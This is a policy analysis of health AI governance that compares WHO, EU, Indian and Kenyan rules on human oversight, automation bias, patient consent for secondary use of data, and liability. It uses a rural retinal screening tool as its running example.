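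An eye doctor who confirms every result from the retinal tool is in the loop. A grader who rechecks a sample of photographs each year is on the loop, and a health department that can confine the tool to certain clinics or switch it off is in command. The group thought human intervention in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable, but it wanted more extensive testing and stricter governance where people can exercise less oversight. A ministry can apply this by requiring more evidence before it lets a tool work with less supervision. WHO's call for "full control" is harder to reconcile with software that sends thousands of people home without human review.

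In SAHI, India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare says, in language close to WHO's, that humans "must always remain in control". SAHI later lists human-in-the-loop oversight among the requirements that a tool's risk tier "may" bring. So although the principle is absolute, whether a person checks individual cases depends on risk tiers that nobody has yet defined.

SAHI also makes people accountable for what AI does "based on the function they perform". This works well for the company responsible for the software and for whoever maintains the cameras, but badly for a nurse whose job is to pass on a result she cannot check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A person in this position is blamed for a system she had little control over, even if someone else pays the compensation.

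### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The AI Act divides the work between the company and the buyer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the oversight rule, the company must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build safeguards into the software, tell the deployer which ones to put in place, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

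- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its results correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse a result;
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as hospitals or ministries, to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Authority is the most demanding of these requirements. A nurse who needs a district officer's permission to depart from the tool's answer doesn't have it, however well trained she is. But the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so one doctor could be the named overseer for forty clinics. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and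 tell staff and their representatives before using the system in a workplace.

Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act's rule on automation bias divides responsibility unevenly. The company has to make awareness of the bias possible, although much of the problem arises from the hospital's workload and routines, and from the design of the software. They also doubt that anyone could enforce a duty to enable awareness. A warning on the screen would arguably satisfy it, even though a nurse with 60 patients waiting would dismiss it. They propose that the technical standards under the Act should reflect research on how people work with AI, and require both the company and the deployer to follow it.

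Compliance is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which need few resources but may miss whether oversight works, and experiments with real users, which need many and apply only to the setting tested. At a clinic, an inspector could use a checklist to confirm that there is a trained nurse and a stop button, or run an experiment that gives the nurse some wrong AI results and counts how many she catches.

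### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Researchers have run experiments of this kind, mostly outside working clinics, and the results are poor. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
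|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the supposed AI was. The radiologists never read images without suggestions, so harder images could explain some of the gap. A good product is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The study might be too pessimistic for that reason, or real users might be less alert because they have seen the software be right hundreds of times in a row.

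Doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on AI still reasoned less well when a chatbot gave them faulty advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 of these doctors six written cases to work through with a chatbot's advice. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for doctors who saw only sound advice.

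Human review can also make a good tool's results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments, only some of them in medicine. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The loss came mainly in tasks where the AI was stronger. Reading retinal photographs may be such a task, since Google's software caught far more of the cases that needed referral than the Thai programme's graders did. If those graders could cancel the software's referrals, they would cancel some that were correct.

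Oversight can still help. The very experienced radiologists caught nearly half of the wrong suggestions, and doctors know things that the software doesn't, such as that the patient has just lost vision in one eye. But these findings show that a rule that merely puts a person next to the machine provides less safety than it appears to. In a 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green concluded that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt the system. The cheapest way to do this in the rural clinics is to include photographs with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong result in the nurses' training sessions, and to record how often the nurses object.

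### Skill loss after AI use

To overrule a tool, a clinician has to be able to do the task without it, and regular use of AI might erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but used it in only some examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

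Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed along with the technology. Workload could be one cause, because the centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those assisted by AI, and doctors in a hurry find less. Even with AI, the detection rate was only about 25 per cent, lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials elsewhere have generally found that AI raises detection, so a different mix of patients or busier lists probably explain part of the fall. Three months is also a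 short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the highlighting was missing, which harms patients just as much but is easier to reverse.

Losing a skill to software is safe only while the software is available. The clinics' connections drop in the afternoon, an update can go wrong, and the AI Act requires a way to stop the system. If the software has read every photograph for five years, a ministry that stops it may find nobody in the district who can read one. The ministry could keep the city hospital's readers under contract to grade a few hundred photographs a year without seeing the tool's answer. This would keep the readers in practice, and their grades could also serve as the random recheck of patients the tool sent home.

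### Control at the scale of eSanjeevani

The largest test of human control is already running in India, on the telemedicine service eSanjeevani. In its most common form, a health worker sits with the patient at a local centre and connects by video to a doctor elsewhere. The software uses the recorded symptoms to list possible diagnoses, known as a differential diagnosis, and the doctor decides. On paper, this is what WHO's experts wanted, with several options and a human choice. Indian rules require it too. The Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020, which form part of doctors' code of conduct, allow AI to assist a doctor but not to counsel patients or prescribe, and the final prescription must come directly from a registered doctor.

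The 282 million consultations between April 2023 and early 2026 average roughly 270,000 a day. If the list omitted the right diagnosis in one consultation in a hundred, doctors would have worked from a misleading list in 2.8 million consultations. The number of patients harmed would depend on how often doctors noticed the omission. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare credits the system with better and more consistent consultations and cites the number of uses as support, but that number measures only how widely the system is used. SAHI's account of eSanjeevani doesn't give the accuracy of the lists or the share that doctors rejected. Yet SAHI uses a clinical decision support system, the type of tool eSanjeevani relies on, as its example of a high-risk clinical tool that could face stringent oversight.

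The rejection rate alone would not be enough. If doctors depart from the list in one consultation in 200, either the software is excellent or the doctors have stopped thinking about its suggestions. To find out which, the ministry could have independent doctors review a random sample of perhaps 2,000 consultations without seeing the software's suggestions. If they disagreed with the list far more often than the treating doctors had, the treating doctors would be exercising little real control.

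The ministry could learn even more by hiding the list in a small, randomly chosen share of consultations and comparing diagnoses, prescriptions and return visits. Before April 2023 every consultation took place without the list, so this would deprive nobody of established care. The software could also prompt the doctor for a first impression before showing the list. That takes a few seconds per patient, which adds up over 270,000 consultations a day, so the ministry might reserve it for symptoms, such as chest pain, where a missed diagnosis can kill.

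### Prescribing with and without a doctor

China has stricter rules than WHO or the EU. Under rules for online medical care that the National Health Commission and its partner agencies issued in 2022, the doctor who sees the patient must personally write the prescription. AI may not replace the doctor, and providers may not use it to generate prescriptions automatically. The ban makes sense where online clinics have close ties to pharmacies that profit from every sale. It is also easy to understand, and inspectors can look for prescriptions that no doctor wrote. But it can't guarantee that doctors pay attention. A doctor who approves 200 drafts an hour may technically comply while exercising less judgment than a doctor in eSanjeevani who has the list in front of her and takes five minutes.

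The American state of Utah, by contrast, announced a trial in January 2026 in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic illnesses without a doctor approving each one. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the software can renew prescriptions on its own.

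There is a good case for starting with renewals, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and patients who can't get an appointment often stop taking their tablets. But if doctors find no serious errors among 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, or 1,200 in every 100,000. The initial review can catch a bad system, but it can't establish that a dangerous mistake, such as renewing a drug that harms failing kidneys, is rare enough. To establish that, Utah needs to keep sampling renewals and have a way to learn of patients who end up in hospital. In the EU group's terms, the trial moves from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight, and its safety depends on how closely people monitor the system after that change.

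### What patients and clinicians can find out

Human control depends on information, so WHO's experts asked that, before anyone designs or deploys a tool, enough be published or documented for the public to have a real debate about it. This information should cover the tool's assumptions and limits, where its data came from, how people labelled the data, and how the developers built the model. In their advice to care providers, the experts also said that source code should be fully disclosed.

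Full disclosure of the code would help a university find errors and make it harder for a company to hide them, but it would do little for a rural hospital, which has nobody to read it. The code also explains few of a modern image-reading system's answers, because these depend mostly on millions of numbers learned in training. A company might also refuse to sell on such terms. The AI Act generally keeps code confidential, but authorities can demand it for a high-risk system if they need it to check compliance and testing has not been enough. A small ministry would probably gain more from the right to run its own photographs through the software, and from a clause that releases the code to it if the company goes bankrupt.

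Under the EU group's principle of explicability, companies should be open about what a system is for and what it can do, and people affected by a decision should get an explanation of it as far as possible. Where nobody can explain an individual result, the group accepted other safeguards, such as records that let an auditor trace what happened. It expected more explanation where an error would have more serious consequences. Article 13 of the EU AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, which must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the results and must come with clear instructions.

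SAHI is more modest. It asks developers to communicate a tool's use, limits and risk in a form that "intended users" can understand. "Where feasible", clinicians and administrators should also get information that helps them understand how the system behaves. Neither provision covers patients, because the intended user in a clinic is the nurse.

Patients have stronger rights in the EU, but the coverage is uneven. The AI Act requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system has helped to decide about them only if the system is on the Act's list of uses. The right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86* has the same limit. It lets people ask the deployer what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that they consider harmful. AlgoSoc points out that this right applies only where the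 GDPR does not already provide one. The GDPR's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2025 credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a mathematical formula does not satisfy that right and that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to them.

The retinal tool is high-risk as a medical device and not through the list, so the result depends on who else is in the room:

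| Decision in an EU country | Must somebody tell the patient about the AI? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A program on the Act's list refuses free spectacles, and an official confirms it | Yes, under the AI Act | Under the AI Act |
| The retinal tool gives a result, and a doctor weighs it and decides | Not under these rules of the AI Act | Only what national medical law requires of the doctor |
| The retinal tool gives a result, and the nurse reads it out | Yes, under the GDPR, if the decision counts as solely automated | Under the GDPR, with a right to have a person review the decision |

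Oddly, a patient may have a stronger claim to an explanation about spectacles than about the disease that could blind her. Lawmakers presumably assumed that doctors would explain a diagnosis, and doctors in most European hospitals do.

Experiments suggest that safety should not depend much on explanations. WHO's experts, like the EU group, warned of a possible trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this for many medical uses, and argues that simple models often do as well as opaque ones on tables of ages, blood tests and diagnoses. Opaque models have been hard to beat on photographs, so companies add an explanation afterwards, often a coloured map of the areas that influenced the result.

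Sayres and colleagues (2019) tested software that grades diabetic retinopathy with 10 eye doctors and about 1,800 retinal photographs. Seeing the software's grade raised the share of moderate or worse disease that the doctors caught from 79 to 88 per cent. Adding a coloured map of the areas that influenced the grade raised it by about one more percentage point, but made the doctors less accurate on healthy eyes, perhaps because a bright patch on the map can be mistaken for a sign of disease.

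Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73 per cent. It fell by 11 points with a deliberately biased model and by 9 points when that model came with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the clinicians didn't know that AI models can have such biases, so the explanatory images that should have exposed the error meant little to them.

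A patient in the rural clinic needs a different kind of explanation, which the ministry can write without examining how the software works. On the earlier figures, the tool refers 1,200 of the 8,000 people with diabetes, and 450 of those referred need treatment. The nurse can therefore tell a referred patient that about four in ten people with the same result need treatment. Of the 6,800 people the tool sends home, 50 have disease that needs treatment, which is fewer than one in a hundred. The nurse should tell everyone sent home that the test can miss disease and that they should return at once if their sight changes.

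### Referral by the retinal tool alone

The tool may refer patients without a clinician's approval if an eye doctor sees them afterwards, because the referral then only makes a human decision happen sooner. The drawback is the 750 unnecessary journeys. Someone at the city hospital could spare many patients the trip by checking the 1,200 referred photographs first, but at 20 minutes each this would take ten weeks' work.

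Sending people home is the riskier decision, but having a person check those decisions would mean reading 6,800 photographs to find 50 missed cases. This would take one grader more than a year, and a reader who sees about 135 correct results for every missed case is unlikely to stay alert. There are precedents for leaving this step to software. In 2018, after a trial with 900 patients in primary care, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system for diabetic eye disease that gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Scotland's screening service has used software for more than a decade to filter out photographs without disease, so that human graders can concentrate on the rest.

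Under the GDPR, a European clinic that worked this way would probably need the patient's explicit consent or a specific law allowing it, because the decision is automated and uses health data. WHO's standard of full human control would require at least that a clinician could override every result, and the nurse is the only clinician present. In India, SAHI would allow this arrangement if the state considered the nurse to be in control.

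The clinics can give the nurse control she is able to exercise. She should be free to refer anyone the tool would send home, without asking permission, because she may notice a cloudy eye or hear about a sudden loss of vision, and the worst outcome is a wasted journey. Patients can lose their sight if a referral is cancelled, so only an eye specialist who has seen the photograph should make that decision. Patients who don't want the tool to assess their photographs can have the city hospital read them. If the nurse never uses her power to refer, her supervisors should find out whether she agrees with the tool or has stopped checking patients herself.

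## Consent and the use of health data

A patient who refuses the retinal tool can have the city hospital read her photograph, but the company may still want a copy. Training software to read images takes thousands of expert-labelled examples of each disease, and companies rarely take these pictures themselves. To collect 5,000 photographs of eyes that need treatment, a company would have to photograph 80,000 people, which is everyone with diabetes in ten districts like the rural one. Hospitals already have such pictures from treating patients. Training AI on them is called secondary use, which means using health records for any purpose other than the patient's own care. Google trained an early version of its retinal software on about 128,000 photographs that clinics in the US and three Indian eye hospitals had taken while screening patients.

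The WHO guidance, EU law and India's texts all allow secondary use of health data, but they differ on whether patients must be asked first and what patients get in return.

### Explicit consent in the WHO guidance

WHO's experts want a country to have a data protection law before it brings AI into its health system. The law should give people rights over their health data, and an independent authority should have the power and money to enforce them. A ministry in a country without such a law would have to wait for parliament to pass one, which could take years, before buying the retinal tool. In the meantime, it could write the same protections into the purchase contract, but patients can seldom sue over a contract between a ministry and a company.

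The experts also ask for explicit consent to secondary use, meaning that the patient has to do something to show agreement, such as signing a form or answering a question. In the rural clinics, the nurse would therefore ask whether the tool may read the photograph and, separately, whether the company may keep it to improve its software. The right to refuse without losing care applies here too, so a patient who agrees to the first but not the second should get the same screening as everyone else.

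The clinic should also collect no more than it needs. AI companies would rather have everything, because they don't know in advance which details will improve a model. The nurse needs the photograph, the patient's age and a way to reach her. The ministry can justify recording sex, district and camera model because it needs them to check for bias, but it has no good reason to give patients' names or phone numbers to the company.

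Consent protects individuals, and the experts wanted communities to have a say too. They supported data collectives, in which people pool their records and decide together who may use them, and the right of indigenous peoples to control data about themselves.

### Exceptions to consent in the GDPR

Consent plays a smaller part in European law. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of health data and then lists exceptions. Those most relevant to health AI are:

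- the patient has given explicit consent;
- a clinic needs the data for diagnosis, treatment or the management of health services;
- authorities need the data to protect public health, which includes the safety of medical devices;
- researchers need the data for scientific research, under an EU or national law that protects patients' rights.

A company that wants to train software without asking patients for consent will usually rely on the research exception. The recitals count technological development and privately funded studies as research, so a commercial aim doesn't rule a company out. But the exception depends on EU or national law, and national laws vary. Finland has had a single agency for secondary-use permits since 2020, but a company that wanted photographs from several other countries would face a different procedure in each.

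The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, so companies often propose to remove names. That may not be enough for a retinal photograph. Each person's pattern of retinal blood vessels is unique, so anyone with another photograph of the same eye could match the two. Retinal photographs also reveal more than doctors once thought. In 2018, Google researchers trained software to estimate a person's age from these photographs to within about three years, and to tell men from women with high accuracy.

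### Permits under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation came into force on 26 March 2025 and will give researchers and companies one route to health records across the EU. Hospitals, registries and other holders of health data will have to list what they hold and supply it when a national authority, called a health data access body, asks for it. Very small organisations are exempt. Researchers and companies may use the records to train and test AI, including AI in medical devices, but not to advertise, raise someone's insurance premium or turn them down for a job.

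For the maker of the retinal tool, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The company finds suitable photographs in a public catalogue and applies to the access body, explaining its purpose, the data it needs and its safeguards.
2. The access body decides within three months, or six if it extends the deadline.
3. If it grants a permit, the access body asks the hospitals for the photographs, and they normally have three months to supply them. The company gets anonymised data unless it shows that it needs pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the patient's name.
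4. The company trains its software inside a secure processing environment, a computer system that restricts and records what each user does. It can take out only results that contain no personal data.
5. The permit lasts up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once. The company has to publish its results within 18 months of finishing, and may not try to identify anyone.

The access body then has two months to prepare the photographs, so a company could wait about eight months for them even without an extension. The rule on what it may take out is also hard to apply to AI, because the company wants to leave with a trained model and models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should judge each case. An access body will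 need staff who can make that judgement.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation applies in general, but not yet the main duties on secondary use |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use of most data, including patient records, insurance claims and disease registries |
| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use of genetic data, clinical trial data and research cohorts |

Nobody asks patients for consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their mind later. For a few important public purposes, countries may still let public bodies use the records of people who have opted out. Opting out also doesn't affect permits the access body has already granted, so a patient who opts out in 2030 could remain in a company's training data until 2039.

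### Opt-in and opt-out

The European rule includes the data of patients who say nothing, while WHO's excludes it. The best argument for the European rule is that asking for consent first distorts the data. When Canadian hospitals set up a stroke registry in the early 2000s, nurses asked patients or their families for consent, and at most about half of eligible patients joined. About 7 per cent of those who joined died in hospital, compared with about 22 per cent of those who did not, because many of the sickest patients died or left before anyone could ask them. Software trained on such a registry would underestimate the severity of strokes.

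The distortion can be smaller or harder to predict. A 2009 review of 17 studies found that patients who agreed to the use of their records often differed from those who did not, but in no consistent direction. Requiring consent may still leave some groups underrepresented. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 patients belong to a minority, and 60 per cent of the majority but only 30 per cent of the minority agree to share their photographs. The minority's share of the data falls from 20 to 11 per cent. If instead everyone is included by default, and 5 per cent of the majority and 15 per cent of the minority opt out, the minority's share is 18 per cent.

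The argument for WHO's rule is that a patient's failure to object to a training database she has never heard of is not evidence that she agrees to it. She let the nurse photograph her eye to find out whether she was going blind. People who haven't objected may quickly do so when they learn more. After the British government announced in 2021 that it would collect family doctors' records from across England, more than a million people opted out in a single month, and the government put the plan on hold.

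Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2025) warn in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* that people who expect their data to be used to monitor or punish them may avoid testing and treatment, especially for stigmatised illnesses such as HIV and tuberculosis. Avoiding care harms them more than refusing to share their records would, and it biases the data because they are missing from it.

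The 2016 guidelines that the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences prepared with WHO already offer a compromise by letting researchers use data from routine care on an opt-out basis if patients know about this use, understand it, and have a real chance to object. The EU can plausibly meet those conditions, and it adds a permit, a secure environment and fines. A rural district with a paper register and no access body probably can't. If a company there copies patients' photographs to its own servers, nobody is checking a list of refusals, and asking each patient is the only protection left. Even then, consent is weak if the nurse asks while she is holding the camera. She should ask to use the photograph for AI training after she has given the result, when the patient no longer has any reason to fear being refused the test.

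### India's data protection law

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 sets a standard for consent that looks strict. Joshi, Baisil and colleagues (2026) quote it in *AI ethics in Indian healthcare*, a review of 15 Indian and international texts. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, with a clear affirmative action, and it covers only the data that the stated purpose requires. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for a user's phone contacts. The app doesn't need them for a consultation, so even a user who agrees has not validly consented to sharing them. By the same logic, consent to eye screening does not cover using the patient's data to train an AI model.

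Most of these duties do not take effect until May 2027, under rules the government issued in November 2025. Until then, companies follow more limited rules from 2011, which require written consent before they collect medical records. The 2023 Act also has no special category for health data, so a retinal photograph gets the same protection as a shopping history.

The Act has wide exceptions. It does not apply to research if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the researchers follow standards set out in the rules. Training an AI model fits this description well, because the company uses a patient's photograph without deciding anything about her. The Act doesn't define research, so a company could argue that developing a commercial product qualifies. The state can provide benefits and services using some data it already holds, without asking for consent again.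 The government can also exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security, and start-ups from some duties.

Joshi and colleagues are most concerned about a clause that allows the use of data without consent for treatment or health services during an epidemic or other threat to public health. They argue that an authority could present training a tuberculosis model on millions of records as a response to such a threat. That reading seems too broad, since the clause is about providing care, and training a model contributes to care only indirectly. The research exemption is the easier way to avoid seeking consent, and the main check on its use is the ethics committee. Under ICMR's guidelines, researchers should explain what the software does, what the clinician does and how the algorithm could go wrong, but a company that never goes to a committee can ignore the guidelines.

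### Consent-based exchange and SAHI's proposals

India has also built a system that could make consent practical. The Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, the national digital health network, assigns a health ID number to each person who joins and links it to records that stay with the hospitals and laboratories that made them. A doctor who wants a record from another institution sends a request that specifies the purpose, the type of record, the dates it covers and how long she needs access. The patient receives the request in a phone app and can approve, narrow or refuse it. If he approves, the institution holding the record sends it in encrypted form to the doctor's institution. He can withdraw permission later.

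The network's purpose codes already include research on a particular disease, so it could in principle send each patient a request to let a company train AI on their photographs. This would come close to meeting WHO's standard at little cost per person. The requests would work badly for patients without a smartphone, and for those who rely on a health worker to press the button for them, because the health worker would be making the choice.

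In SAHI, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare relies mainly on anonymised data. Recommendation 12 calls for standards on anonymising records in proportion to "risk and rarity". Rarity matters because a record without a name can still identify one person, such as the only 30-year-old in a small district with an unusual eye disease. The ministry wants these data available for public health, research and innovation. None of its recommendations on data lets patients opt out, so SAHI depends even more on good anonymisation than the European system does.

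Recommendation 9 proposes incentives for "high-value contributors", the hospitals and laboratories that supply data. If the government pays by the volume or neatness of the data, most of the money will go to large city hospitals with good cameras and clean records. That would work against Recommendation 10, which calls for data from diverse care settings. Paying rural clinics more per record would serve both aims.

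The ministry also proposes that the law could require a few categories of data sharing for public health, with strict limits on what the data is used for. As a precedent, doctors in India have had to report tuberculosis cases to the government since 2012, and health services could not trace an outbreak if patients could keep their cases secret. The difficulty is deciding which kinds of sharing to make compulsory. Reporting that a patient has tuberculosis helps protect her neighbours, but handing over her chest X-ray to train a company's software does so only indirectly, if at all. SAHI leaves the list of categories to be decided later.

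### Kenya's agreement with the United States

The risks grow when data leave the country, because a patient's own courts may have no power over whoever receives them. Kenya has tested this in court. In December 2025 its government signed a five-year health agreement under which the United States would provide $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million, mostly for HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and outbreaks. It came with a data-sharing agreement that, People Daily reports, was to run for seven years, two years longer than the funding.

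The agreements were not about AI, but the dispute over them is about secondary use of health data. According to Semafor, the US embassy said that the agreement only wrote down existing policy and that Americans would see aggregated data, which don't identify anyone. This is a reasonable starting point, since a government that pays for HIV treatment has to know how many people receive it. Maleche and colleagues list further safeguards in the text: Kenya would keep ownership of the data, its law would prevail in a disagreement, and the United States could use the data only for the agreed purposes.

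They doubt that these promises would have worked. The permitted purposes ranged from disease surveillance to analytics and emergency response, so almost any use might have qualified, and Kenya had no clear way to check what happened to the data abroad. They think ownership without control risks being symbolic. Munga and Mosero (2026) go further in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, finding no binding restrictions on later uses and no clear limits on passing the data to others. They warn that Kenyan data could end up in datasets for training AI, and point out that analysts can often re-identify people in supposedly anonymous health data by linking it to other sources.

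Neither analysis found a way to enforce a ban on other uses, so their disagreement over whether the text contained one matters less. According to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026), the Consumer Federation of Kenya, one of the petitioners, made the same point to the High Court, arguing that Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall or restrict the data once they had left the country. The argument is even stronger for AI, because deleting a photograph does not remove what a model has learned from it.

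The court suspended the deal within weeks, and on 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi struck down both agreements with immediate effect. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a statement from the health-rights group that Maleche heads, attributes the ruling to a lack of proper public participation, transparency and accountability in how the government made the agreements. An Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Court nullifies US$2.5b ‘America First’ health deal* (2026), adds that the judge found the data-sharing agreement itself unconstitutional. The government will appeal. If the ruling rests mainly on process, a later government could hold a public debate and then sign much the same terms.

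Munga and Mosero count 22 African governments that signed such agreements with the United States within three months, while Zimbabwe refused over data sharing and Zambia raised objections. Nigeria signed, and a separate agreement requires it to start sharing requested disease specimens within five days, according to allAfrica's *Kenyan Court Voids $2.45 Billion U.S. Health Deal* (2026). The United States may pass the specimens to American organisations that develop tests and treatments.

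### Sharing the benefits

WHO's experts want the people whose data trained a tool to share in its benefits. Negotiators can easily leave this out, as they did in Kenya's agreement, which guaranteed the country no share of the products developed from its data. Devex reports that Kenya declined to share physical specimens but agreed to share the genetic sequences of pathogens within Kenyan law. Companies can develop vaccines and tests from sequences alone. Negotiators left benefits to be decided later, case by case, when a country that has already handed over its data has little left to bargain with.

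Health AI offers some better examples. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London gave the AI company DeepMind about a million eye scans and was to receive any resulting product free at its 30 sites for five years. In 2024 Google announced that its partners in India and Thailand would provide six million AI screenings for diabetic eye disease over ten years at no cost to patients. Both promises would benefit the kind of patients whose images made the software possible. But Moorfields gains nothing unless a product reaches its clinics, and Google made its offer voluntarily, without patients having any right to demand it.

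A small ministry can ask for similar terms before sending the first photograph. It could negotiate a lower licence fee for as long as the company uses the district's photographs, or the right to keep the expert labels that the company adds to them. The labels may be worth more than a discount, because a local university could use them to train or test its own software. A share of profits is hard to collect, even if it sounds fairer, because nobody can say how much of a product's value came from one district's photographs.

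### The photographs the company may keep

The company may have both old photographs from city hospitals and new ones from rural clinics. Whether it can use them depends mainly on what the patients agreed to.

| The patient | WHO guidance | EU law | India's 2023 Act, from May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was never asked | The company may not train on the photograph | It may do so under a research law or, from March 2029, with a permit in a secure environment | It may do so if the research exemption covers it |
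| Agreed to training | It may, for the purpose she agreed to | It may, for the purpose she agreed to | It may, for the purpose she agreed to |
| Refused | It may not | It may not under any permit granted after she opted out | Unclear, because the research exemption has no opt-out |

The GDPR reaches further than the AI Act because it covers the processing of personal data by a company's European offices, wherever the patients live. A company in Germany that trains its software on photographs from a rural clinic in Kenya needs a legal basis under the GDPR as well as permission under Kenyan law, which generally requires health data to stay on servers in the country.

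A ministry should set its own terms in the contract rather than rely on these laws. The contract can make the company only a processor that reads each photograph on the ministry's behalf, returns the result and then deletes its copy. The ministry keeps the originals for patients' next visits and for rechecking people sent home because of the tool's result. If the company wants to train on the photographs, it can ask for those of patients who agreed and do the training on the ministry's or a university's computers. The contract should also cover patients who later withdraw consent. The ministry can remove a patient's photograph from the training set at once, but the company can't easily take it out of a finished model, so the contract should require the company to leave it out the next time it trains one. The nurse should tell patients this before they decide whether to agree.

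## Responsibility and compensation for harm

The photographs that the ministry keeps for rechecking can also become evidence. Suppose a nurse photographs the eyes of a woman with diabetes, and the tool shows "come back next year". Nine months later, she has a bleed in her right eye and loses most of the sight in it. A specialist looks at the old photograph and finds disease that already needed treatment at the time.

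When an AI screening tool misses a woman's disease, the company may have trained its software on too few patients like her, or released a bad update. The ministry may have bought a cheaper camera than the instructions require, or the nurse may have taken a blurred picture with 60 people waiting. Or nobody may have done anything wrong, since a tool with 90 per cent sensitivity misses one in ten people with the disease even when it works as promised. The woman can't tell which happened, because the company has the software and the test results and the ministry has the records. Most legal systems still expect her to prove what went wrong if she sues.

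### WHO's collective responsibility

WHO's experts start with human warranty, in which patients and clinicians evaluate a tool before any harm occurs. They agree with the designers on the points at which people will check the algorithm, and a regulator or similar authority validates the work. For the retinal tool, eye doctors and people with diabetes might decide that a grader should recheck some of the patients sent home each year. The name is confusing because the warranty gives patients no basis for a claim. It comes from French bioethics debates, where *garantie humaine* means something closer to a human safeguard.

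For harm that has already happened, the experts suggested a bolder approach, collective responsibility, because they feared that when many people contribute to a decision, "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". Everyone who helped to develop or deploy the tool would be responsible for the harm, whatever they intended and however little control they had. The woman would not have to find out whether the software or the camera failed, and the company and the ministry could dispute that between themselves.

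Taken literally, the model also covers the nurse, who can neither inspect the software nor choose the camera. It makes more sense for organisations, which can buy insurance and change how they work. The experts lean the same way, since they give institutions a duty to take responsibility for the decisions of algorithms they use, even if nobody can explain those decisions in detail. They also want an inquiry into the roles of the manufacturer and the clinical users. The duty and the inquiry are compatible if the patient is compensated before the inquiry starts.

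The experts want governments and companies to provide prompt redress, including compensation, rehabilitation and a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. For the woman, rehabilitation could mean training to live with poor sight. The guarantee would mean little unless the ministry rechecked other people the same version of the software had sent home.

The experts say ministries should revise their liability rules to make all this possible, but offer no model law. Where courts are slow, a fund that compensates patients without proof of fault may help them more than a new right to sue. New Zealand and Sweden have compensated medical injuries in this way since the 1970s. In 2021, WHO and its partners set up a similar scheme for COVID-19 vaccines in 92 poorer countries and territories, funded by a small levy on each dose.

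A levy on screening could also finance a compensation fund. In the district, the tool misses 50 people. If ten of them lose their sight before their next visit and the fund pays each of them $4,000, it needs $40,000, or $5 for each of the 8,000 people screened. That is a lot for a poor health service, and some ministries would rather spend it on surgery. A fund that always pays also weakens the company's incentive to improve its software, so the fund should be able to reclaim the money from the company when the tool is defective.

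### Product liability in the EU

The accountability section of the EU's 2019 guidelines calls for redress that is accessible, especially to vulnerable people, and for protection of people who report harmful effects. The guidelines do not settle who should pay for redress.

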